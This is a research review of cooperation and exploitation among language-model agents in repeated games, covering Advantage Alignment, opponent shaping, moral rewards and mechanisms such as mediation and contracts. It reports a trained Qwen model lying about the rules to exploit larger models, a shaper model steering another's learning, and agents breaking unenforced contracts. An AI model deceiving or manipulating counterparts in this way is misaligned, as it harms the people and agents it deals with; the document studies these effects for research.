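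Whatever reciprocity the models started with was therefore not enough. The games had a fixed length, but backward induction is unlikely to explain the result, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length. However, the models were small, and a model that reciprocates as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6 might respond differently to the same training.

### Exploiting larger models

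Next, Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI that did not learn during the experiment. The small model started badly, but after about 50 training steps it earned more than its opponent, and the gap kept growing.

The small model did this partly by lying about the rules. In one exchange, it held scissors against GPT-OSS-120B's rock. It said that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it, and told GPT-OSS-120B to claim less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Its written reasoning worked through the arithmetic without checking whether scissors beat rock. The training rewarded only points, so the small model must have learned to lie because lying earned it more of them. Models that trained against copies of themselves had no partner that accepted such lies so readily, and they mostly told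 the truth about their hands.

The same trick worked on GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, after about 150 training steps, although this experiment was run only once. Both victims were set to a low level of reasoning, and it takes little thought to see that rock beats scissors. Newer models, or the same models with more reasoning, might be much harder to fool. But when a company deploys a fixed model, other people's agents can practise against it and may find less obvious weaknesses.

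### Rewarding the total

A simple remedy is to reward each agent for both players' combined points. That total is highest when both cooperate, so each agent's incentive no longer conflicts with the group's. In Trust-and-Split, agents with this reward averaged 49.9 points out of a possible 50 when they played each other.

Agents that count the other player's points as their own averaged 17.5 points against greedy agents, while the greedy agents got 50.6, compared with the 27.5 they get against each other. Such an agent has no reason to stop cooperating when the other player takes advantage of it, because punishing that player would lower the combined score. This approach works inside a company that controls every agent, but not when agents meet strangers.

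### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate with each other and defend themselves against greedy ones. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which other researchers, including some of the same team, had developed for small networks. An action's advantage is the amount by which it does better than the player's average in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to its advantage for the player who took it. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the other player:

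*A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ × (the sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*ₖ over all earlier rounds *k*)

Here *A*ₜ is the action's advantage for the agent in the current round, *t*, and *B*ₜ is its advantage for the co-player. The sum covers the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting most. The number γ determines how quickly older rounds lose weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Training makes the action more likely if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative.

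Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and there has been one earlier round. Cooperating in the current round has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the co-player. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was +2, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the extra term is 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = +4.86. The total is 3.86, so the training reinforces cooperation. If the earlier advantage was −2, the extra term is −4.86 and the total is −5.86, so the training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training would.

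| Agent's advantage in the earlier round | Own payoff only | Summed rewards | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | +2 | +3.86 |
| −2 | −1 | +2 | −5.86 |

In this example, training on the agent's own payoff always discourages cooperation and training on summed rewards always encourages it, regardless of what happened in the earlier round. Advantage Alignment in effect makes the agent value the co-player's points when earlier play has gone well for the agent, and count them against an action when it has gone badly.

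The formula follows from the assumption that the co-player tends to choose actions that increase its own long-run payoff. If the co-player has just helped the agent, the agent gains by making sure the co-player benefits from doing so, because the co-player will then be more likely to help again. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate, even though it maximises only its own payoff.

### How well it worked

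The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents with each kind of training, all based on the same Qwen model. The cooperative agents are those trained on summed rewards.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's points | Co-player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
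| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents earned much more with each other than greedy agents did, and lost little to greedy agents. They also took some advantage of the cooperative agents, which never retaliate. With each other, they averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 points in the prisoner's dilemma and reached about 86% of the highest possible total in Split No-Comm.

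A new agent learned to cooperate when it trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent with only its own points as the reward. The opposite happened with GPT-OSS-120B, although the learner's method was the same. So whether an agent trained on its own payoff learns to cooperate or cheat depends on how much cheating the other player allows.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two games of division, even though the prompt explained what counted as cooperating in each.

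The training was unreliable, though. Piche and colleagues ran it eight times per game, and in both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended with greedy agents. If the two failed runs of Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 points, the other six must have averaged about 46, so successful runs did better than the overall average suggests. With the same settings, a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down in all three runs and wrote malformed answers. If β, the strength of the extra term, is too large, an agent can also increase the term by doing badly itself, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

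The method also requires the other player's advantages during training, though not afterwards. A company can supply them when it trains two copies of its own model, but a competitor is unlikely to share its agent's rewards.

### Varied co-players

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate through ordinary training, with no extra term and no access to the other player's rewards. They changed only whom the agents played. Each learning agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple program, drawn at random from all those that choose according to the last round's moves. Every game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents weren't told which kind of co-player they had, so they had to infer it from the moves.

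With this mixture, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect against each other when they trained only with another learner, or when the researchers told them at the start who their co-player was. The result held for two different learning methods.

Weis and colleagues explain it in three steps, each of which they tested separately. First, an agent that meets many kinds of program learns to work out during a game how its co-player behaves and to adapt. Second, such an agent can be extorted, meaning that the other player rewards its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When they froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. Third, when two extortionate agents met, each pressured the other into cooperating more, and further training strengthened the change.

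This also explains why naming the co-player ruined cooperation. An agent that already knows whom it is facing does not need to learn from the other player's moves, so those moves influence it less.

These were small networks, and Weis and colleagues only suggest that the same would happen with language models. Language models do adapt to what they read during a conversation, as the explanation requires, but Piche and colleagues' models still became greedy when they trained against copies of themselves. Adding older versions of the same model as opponents, without the Advantage Alignment term, didn't help. Older versions may be too similar to force an agent to work out whom it is playing, or ten rounds may be too few for it to matter. Training a language model against a more varied set of co-players would be a simple way to find out.

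### Shaping another model's learning

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when one language model influences how another learns. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b, a very small Google model. One player, an ordinary learner, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, and its prompt included a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. Its training could therefore reward it for moves that changed the other player's later behaviour.

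| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner with a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It held that lower rate for a while to keep the other player cooperating, and finally defected almost all the time. The other player ended up cooperating in nearly every round. In chicken, the shaper stopped swerving early in training and left the other player to swerve.

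The prisoner's dilemma result partly reflects how badly the victim learned. The victim averaged 0.10 points a round, when always defecting would have guaranteed at least 1. It could see only the last round, and nobody has shown that a larger model would be as easy to influence. Still, the shaper succeeded without knowing the victim's internal workings or how it learned, and did so whether the victim started out cooperating about 75% or about 25% of the time.

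In the stag hunt, the shaper used the same ability to help both players. Both always learned to hunt the stag, because that was also the best outcome for the shaper, whereas 90% of runs without this ability ended with both hunting hares.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was its highest payoff. The ordinary learner kept the usual payoffs, but all the runs now ended in cooperation. When the shaper's reward was instead the sum of both players' points, it cooperated while the other player defected. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in agents with summed rewards.

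### Moral rewards

A developer can also change what the agent is rewarded for. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma-2-2b on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with several kinds of reward. One was a selfish reward that counted the model's own points, another was a utilitarian reward that counted both players' points, and a third was a rule-based reward that penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated.

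A model that had first learned to play for its own points became less selfish when researchers continued its training with a moral reward. This suggests that selfish behaviour learned in training need not be permanent, at least in a small model playing the game in which it learned that behaviour.

The utilitarian moral reward is the same as the summed reward, so it is likely to produce agents that others can exploit. The rule-based one should protect an agent better, because it allows the agent to defect against a defector. But if two agents both start by defecting, neither breaks the rule, so the rule alone gives them no reason to start cooperating.

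Language models can also be trained on examples instead of rewards. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) wrote one utility function for a selfish player and another for a player with moral motives. They calculated each player's best choices in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices. This method lets the developer decide exactly which values to teach, but the developer also has to specify what the player believes others will do, since the best choice can depend on it.

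### Do habits carry over to other games?

All this training took place in particular games, but a deployed agent will mostly face situations its developers did not foresee. Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each of their three games and did not test them in the other two. Their results do not show whether a model that learned to be greedy when dividing coins would also be greedy with a customer.

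Tennant and colleagues did test this, by having models trained on the prisoner's dilemma play four other games with two players and two actions. Some of the moral strategies carried over. But the utilitarian model also cooperated where cooperating was harmful, and it behaved differently when the labels of the two actions were swapped. It had evidently learned, to some extent, to prefer a particular action rather than to work out which action was best for both players. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model learned anything general, and the label result supports that objection.

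The *Memory Curse* experiments provide some better evidence of transfer between games. Training Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning in one game also made it cooperate in two others. Those examples taught a way of thinking about the future, which may transfer more easily than a preference for one of two labels. However, all three games reward cooperation over a long series of rounds, so the same habit was useful in each.

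Models can also carry lessons from one game into another where they should not. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play a series of short games, including three-round prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson for the players' next prompt. The models then played a ten-round public goods game in which they could punish each other. They earned an average of 153.6 tokens, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by groups that had played no earlier games.

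Many of the models had concluded from the short games that others would always defect. One decided to defect from the first round because of what it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, although the new game was longer and allowed punishment. When the researchers replaced the lessons with empty advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the average payoff rose to 251.1 tokens, so the lessons had lowered it. But Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 0% both with and without the lessons, so it is unclear how the models given empty advice earned so much more. The lessons were only text in the prompt, so the experiment did not change the models themselves.

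Even training that has nothing to do with games can change how a model plays them. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of openly available models at three stages: after learning to predict text, after learning from example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Developers usually use the last two stages to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds in seven games, and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

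In the six games with two actions, showing the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the text predictors, 8 points after training on examples, and 11 points after the final stage. Most of the increase in this effect therefore came from learning to imitate example answers, before any reinforcement learning. With the longer record, the trained assistants also cooperated less on average than the text predictors in all six games.

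The difference was largest in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each player could give up some of its own payoff to help the other two. The text predictors helped about 54% of the time, compared with about 14% after training on examples and 10% after the final stage. The predictors helped equally often whether the others gained 2.4 times what the helper gave up or only 1.1 times, as they would if they were choosing almost at random. Part of the later decline may therefore come from models starting to respond to the payoffs.

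In one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, a later stage of training on following instructions raised cooperation again, but the longer record still reduced cooperation more than it did in the original text predictor.

Liu, Du and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned when defection is safe. They showed the models the same record of earlier rounds and told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. In the public goods game, the models contributed 74% of the time when told the round was the last and 73% when told another was likely. But in a game about sharing a limited resource, the prospect of another round raised restraint from 44% to 59%.

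## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

The operator of a marketplace for other companies' agents can't train them to reciprocate, as their developers can, but it can change the game they play. A cooperation mechanism is an addition to a game, such as repetition or a contract, that can make cooperation the better choice for self-interested players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of mechanism using the same models and games.

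### Six models without a mechanism

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each played against all six, including a copy of itself, in four social dilemmas.

The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the first section. Players got 2 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. In the public goods game, three players each kept or gave one point, and the pot grew by half before they shared it. In the trust game, an investor and a receiver chose at the same time. If the investor invested and the receiver shared the proceeds, both got 10 points. If the receiver kept everything instead, the receiver got 20 and the investor got nothing.

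In the traveler's dilemma, two players each pick a whole number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both pick 5, each gets 5, but a player who switches to 4 gets 6 and leaves the other with 2. By the same logic, 3 then beats 4, and 2 beats 3, so game theory predicts that both pick 2.

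The prompts left the games unnamed and labelled the options A0, A1 and so on. They also instructed each model to maximise its total points.

Without a mechanism, every recent model almost always defected, and in most cases did so 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though it kept its points in about 80% of public goods games. Gemini defected whether its reasoning was on or off, so the contrast Li and Shirado found between ordinary and reasoning models had disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues guess that this is because developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models wrote. A later experiment, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), found the same near-universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma, again with GPT-4o as the exception.

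### Selfishness or obedience

In the plain-language summary of *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues write that today's models "consistently choose to look out only for themselves". The summary doesn't mention that the models were told to maximise points, which makes defection the correct answer in a one-shot dilemma. This instruction suits the paper's main purpose, to test whether mechanisms work for selfish players, but it makes the baseline hard to interpret.

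In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. They told the models to maximise either their own payoff or the group's total, or gave them no goal. Every model played with no agreement, with an unenforced agreement, and with an agreement that a program enforced. The models discussed and voted on the agreements before playing. The table shows how often they reached the best total outcome in a prisoner's dilemma where they also chose how much effort to make.

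| Prompt | No agreement | Unenforced agreement | Enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| No goal | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

GPT-4o accounts for nearly all of the 9%. The four newer models almost never reached the best outcome without an agreement, even when they weren't told to be selfish. Huang and colleagues also used simpler games to estimate how much weight each model gave to the total payoff when it had no instructions. Only GPT-4o clearly gave the total any weight. So obedience alone doesn't explain why recent models defect when they see only payoffs.

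However, the instruction made a large difference once the models had an agreement. Models given no goal reached the best outcome in 89% of games, even though nothing enforced the agreement, compared with 10% for models told to maximise their own payoff. The prompts for the discussion suggested fines and payments the models could agree on, which may have hinted that cooperation was wanted. Even so, the *CoopEval* baseline is poor evidence that these models would break a promise if their users had not asked them to maximise their points.

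### How the four mechanisms work

**Repetition.** After each round, the same players meet again with probability 0.8, and they see the last three rounds. As the first section showed, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if the probability of another round is at least 0.5. At 0.8, cooperating throughout earns 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average, while defecting immediately earns 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7.

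**Reputation.** Players change partners at random after every round, but can look up how their new partner has behaved. Tewolde and colleagues tried two versions. One showed only the partner's own recent games. The other also showed the earlier games of the players that partner had faced, the games of those players' partners, and so on.

**Mediation.** A player can hand its decision to a mediator that follows a published plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating too earns 2 points, while defecting independently earns 1 because the mediator then defects as well. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone and sometimes better.

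**Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator now gets 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector gets 3 − 2 = 1. If both defect, each still gets 1. Cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, so the contract makes cooperation the dominant action.

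The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. A contract took effect only if everyone signed.

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four mechanisms, using arguments that game theorists had already made for each. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can support that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing plans at any point in the game, even a point that the plans never lead to, which rules out empty threats. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. The simpler version of reputation supports only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, as do the short records that the models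 were actually given.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. In the repeated game, it gives each player 5 points when they could have had 10. Similarly, a player gains nothing by accepting a contract that the other player will refuse. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the models will reach, so Tewolde and colleagues had to test the models to find out.

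### Results by game

The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is what they would earn if everyone defected and 100% what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
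| Reputation, partner's games only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer history | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts had the highest average, but almost all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts averaged 78% and mediation 77%, and in the trust game simple repetition beat both. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so small differences mean little.

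Mediation probably worked poorly in the public goods game because one player who stays out can make it fail for the other two. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was its best action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts transfer points between players, so one player can do badly even when the group average is good. In public goods games with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78 and Gemini without reasoning 1.64, both above the 1.5 that full cooperation brings. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

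In their written reasoning under the mechanisms, the models mostly cited their own payoffs and equilibrium play. They seem to have cooperated because the mechanisms made cooperation serve their own interests, as intended.

### Letting better-scoring models spread

Users will tend to abandon models that earn less. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues began with equal numbers of each model, then repeatedly increased the share of those that scored well against the current mix. Over 1,000 steps, the gain without a mechanism fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition it rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediation and contracts it rose to almost exactly 100%. They could not apply the test to reputation, because there a model's score depends on a whole series of partners.

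A simplified population shows why the same pressure works in opposite directions. Suppose a share *x* of players cooperate and the rest defect. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator averages 2*x* points and a defector 1 + 2*x*. Defectors always average one point more, so they take over. This is how GPT-4o disappeared from the population.

Now suppose the game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and cooperators stop cooperating with anyone who defects. On average, two cooperators earn 10 points each and two defectors earn 5 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets nothing in the first round and 4 points afterwards, while the defector gets 7 in total. If *x* is the share of cooperators, cooperators average 4 + 6*x* points and defectors 5 + 2*x*. With equal numbers of both, cooperators lead by 7 to 6, and their lead grows as their share rises.

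But if fewer than a quarter of the players are cooperators, defectors score higher and selection eliminates cooperation even though the game is repeated. The encouraging result therefore depends partly on starting with a population in which most models could already reciprocate. Also, only the original six models could spread, and nobody trained a new one to exploit them, as Piche and colleagues did with GPT-OSS-120B.

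Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested deliberate attacks on a simulated market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 produced and bartered three goods over 200 rounds, and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. Of the eight arrangements tested, mediation held up best as hostile agents joined the market. Ng and Shen then repeatedly rewrote the hostile agents' prompts to make them more damaging. The most effective version cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, but trade never collapsed. However, the mediator was part of the simulation's program, so the attackers could not bribe it or take it over.

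### Why reputation did badly

An agent that will probably play again has a reason to protect its record, yet reputation achieved less than a third of the possible gain. In the first round, before anyone had a record, all the models except Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time, by keeping their points in the public goods game and undercutting their partner in the traveler's dilemma. Their next partners could see this, and the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against someone who had defected in the previous round.

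The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

Punishment can also spread. Suppose agent A defects against B because B cheated someone earlier. C, who meets A next, sees only that A defected, and defects in turn. D then sees C's defection. With the longer history, C can see that B had cheated first, but the models did even worse when given it. It was presented as several layers of nested games, which may have been hard for them to follow. The models mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in their reasoning for 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

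Even with perfect records of past behavior, agents need a rule for judging that behavior. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) lists four rules that can sustain cooperation. Under all four, cooperating with a player in good standing counts as good and defecting against one counts as bad. The rules differ on how agents should treat a player in bad standing.

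| Rule | Cooperating with a bad player | Defecting against a bad player |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | bad | good |

If A follows stern judging and C follows image scoring, A can lose its good reputation with C by doing what A thinks is right. The models in *CoopEval* had records but no rule for judging them, and no way to agree on one. In a later essay, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that this may be part of the reason for the poor result, and warns against drawing conclusions from it about reputation in general. Agents could also form reputations by talking about each other, as in the gossip system of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026).

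Random matching made matters worse, because agents could not avoid a known cheat. They could only respond by defecting, which damaged their own record. Ng and Shen cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which agents could cut their links to defectors, and cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using the simpler version of reputation achieved 54% of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%. This seems strange, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round by the chance that the game would last that long. A lower chance of another round gives the early rounds more weight, so if cooperation declines over time, the score rises even when the agents behave the same way.

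It is unclear whether people would have done better. Tewolde and colleagues mention a 2001 experiment in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. But those people were passing on help they had received, not judging strangers by their records.

### What contracts and mediators need

In *CoopEval*, a program collected every payment and carried out every mediator's plan, but real agreements are easier to break. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out through weeks of changing prices, spoiled stock and lost deliveries. Nothing forced them to comply. Agents broke the contract with a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of episodes, and did so about as consistently when it was easy to fulfil. Prompts that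 forbade this or described institutional incentives against it cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less. Huang and colleagues' uninstructed models honoured unenforced agreements at a high rate, but these results suggest that this may not carry over to business.

To enforce an agreement, a court or platform has to know what was agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats providing a record that everyone can see and sign as the main purpose of a contract. The court or platform also needs somebody to penalise. According to *Agent Contracts* (2026), sanctions against an agent itself are useless because developers often create an agent for one task and then discard it. A fine would have to reach the person or company behind the agent.

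Software can make some breaches of contract impossible. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* a system that enforces agreed limits on what an agent does, so that neither side has to inspect or trust the other's agent. This works for a rule such as a spending limit, but no software can guarantee that the food a caterer delivers is fresh.

Contracts also require payoffs that one party can transfer to another. Money meets this requirement, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that someone who gives away an item they are attached to loses more than the recipient gains. Two states in an arms race would have similar trouble compensating each other for restraint.

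Mediators avoid that problem because they need no payments. But a mediator must be able to see who has delegated and act for them, and everyone must trust it to follow its published plan. The plan must also be sound. One of Tewolde and colleagues' sample prompts contains a mediator that cooperates even for a player who delegates alone, which gives the other player a reason to stay out and defect. Most proposals were better. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time, and because there was a vote, a single good proposal was often enough.

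A mechanism that helps honest traders cooperate works equally well for sellers who want to keep prices high. Tewolde argues that tests should therefore record who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it.

### Changing the game or changing the agent

Tewolde argues for mechanisms because they do not depend on goodwill. The operator of an open market cannot assume that every participant has told its agent to be considerate, or that such an instruction would hold under pressure to earn more. Two results support his argument. GPT-4o disappeared from the one-shot games, and greedy agents exploited Piche and colleagues' agents with summed rewards.

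Huang and colleagues reply that no contract covers everything. If two companies' agents build software together, a contract can require both to contribute, but there may be no way to measure how hard each one tries. Their prisoner's dilemma with a choice of effort represents this situation. If we apply their formula to the usual payoffs and multiply by 12 to avoid fractions, two cooperators who both work hard get 22 points each. If one of them slacks, it gets 24 and the other gets 19. If both slack, they get 18 each.

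Under enforced contracts, models with the selfish prompt cooperated 82% of the time but reached the best outcome in only about 40% of games. Models told to maximise the group's total nearly always reached it. When Huang and colleagues removed the choice of effort, so that a contract could cover everything that mattered, the difference between the two groups shrank from 60 percentage points to 16 and was no longer statistically significant.

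The 60-point difference overstates how much the slacking reduced payoffs. A pair with one slacker earns 43 points instead of 44 but is scored as a complete failure. Payoffs under enforced contracts were 63% of what the group-minded models earned without any contract, which is still a substantial loss, though part of it came from outright defection.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no mechanism can eliminate the loss when contracts are incomplete. They assume that in some situations the best outcome is not an equilibrium under any available mechanism, and the loss then follows almost by definition. The assumption is realistic where nobody can verify a breach or penalties are too small, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

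In their fishing simulation, based on GovSim, enforced catch limits did not increase the total catch, largely because the models set them far too low and seldom revised them. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds. Agents instructed to maximise the group's catch did better under every type of contract.

These agents were group-minded only because a prompt told them to be, so the experiments test obedience, as *CoopEval* does in the other direction. The agents also met others with the same instruction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can ruin such a group and come out ahead. They suggest that agents inspect each other's code and admit only those with the right disposition. But a company could show the inspectors one prompt and run another, so the market would need a way to enforce honesty about the agents' values as well.

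## Agents told how alike their decisions are

The mechanisms in *CoopEval* change what agents gain by cooperating. Researchers have also kept the game the same and told each agent how similar its co-player's decisions are to its own. Whether this information should matter to a self-interested player depends on an assumption behind Nash equilibrium.

The claim that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma rests on the assumption that one player can change their choice while the other's stays the same. That assumption is sensible for two strangers but doubtful for two copies of one language model with the same prompt. If the copies always gave the same answer, neither could switch alone. They would either both cooperate and get 2 points each or both defect and get 1 each, and neither could get the 3 points that a lone defector gets.

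Real copies match less closely, because their outputs are partly random and users give them different instructions. But many agents run on the same few models, and different companies train their models on overlapping data, so agents' decisions can be correlated even if they never communicate.

### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a prisoner's dilemma that he mailed to twenty friends in 1983. Each friend made a single choice, which was used against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and if a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

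Fourteen of the twenty players defected. One of them, Sidney Nagel, had wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Hofstadter replied that two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, although neither affects the other. He argued that if reason alone settles the choice, all rational players will choose the same way. They will then get $57 each if they cooperate and $19 each if they defect, so they should cooperate.

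Hofstadter thought this was true even if the other players had already sealed their answers in envelopes. A child who corrects a mistake in her division also changes her mind about what the other children probably wrote, even though she can't change their answers. He called players superrational if they reason this way and expect each other to do so.

Hofstadter's argument is weakest where it moves from "we will all reach the same answer" to "the answer is to cooperate". A defector can agree that rational players think alike and conclude that they will all defect, because defection is the dominant strategy. Hofstadter would say that this defector accepts that the players' choices will match but ignores this when choosing.

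His friends also did not decide alike enough for cooperating to pay. The six cooperators got $15 each, and any one of them would have got $39 by defecting. Some of the six had not used his reasoning. One cooperated to avoid appearing in print as a defector, and another tossed a coin.

### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer built a formal theory on a similar idea. In Roemer (2015), *How we cooperate … perhaps*, each player asks "what action would I most like all of us to take?" If all players have the same answer and act on it, they are in a simple Kantian equilibrium, named after Kant's rule that one should act as one would want everyone to act. In the prisoner's dilemma the answer is to cooperate, because each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. This is not altruism, because players consider only their own payoffs, just as two people may build a house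 together only because each needs somewhere to live.

Roemer (2018) proves in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* that such an equilibrium is efficient in two common kinds of game, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. These are games where each player always gains when others do more, as with contributions to a public good, and games where each player always loses when others do more, as with fishing in a shared lake. The theory works best when the players' positions are interchangeable, because otherwise they usually disagree about which action everyone should take.

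Roemer accepts that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution of a truly one-shot game, whereas Hofstadter claims that reason requires cooperation even then. Roemer says people ask the Kantian question when experience has given them grounds to trust others. Some people, for example, recycle only if enough of their neighbours do. On this view, two copies of a model that meet once need some reason to trust each other, which a similarity score might provide.

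### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers disagree about whether a player should consider results that its action is correlated with but does not cause. Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the action after which the player could expect the best results, whether or not the action causes them.

Evidential and causal decision theory conflict in Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box, but only if it predicted that the player would leave the clear one. Evidential theorists take just the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Fourny (2017) links taking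 both boxes to Nash's assumption that a player's choice is independent of what others have already done.

The best argument for the causal side is that an agent's choice can correlate with its copy's without influencing it. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for coffee, while coffee itself is harmless. Drinking coffee is then evidence of heart disease, but giving it up protects nobody. By the same reasoning, cooperating with a copy is a mistake, because it doesn't change what the copy does, and defecting earns one more point either way.

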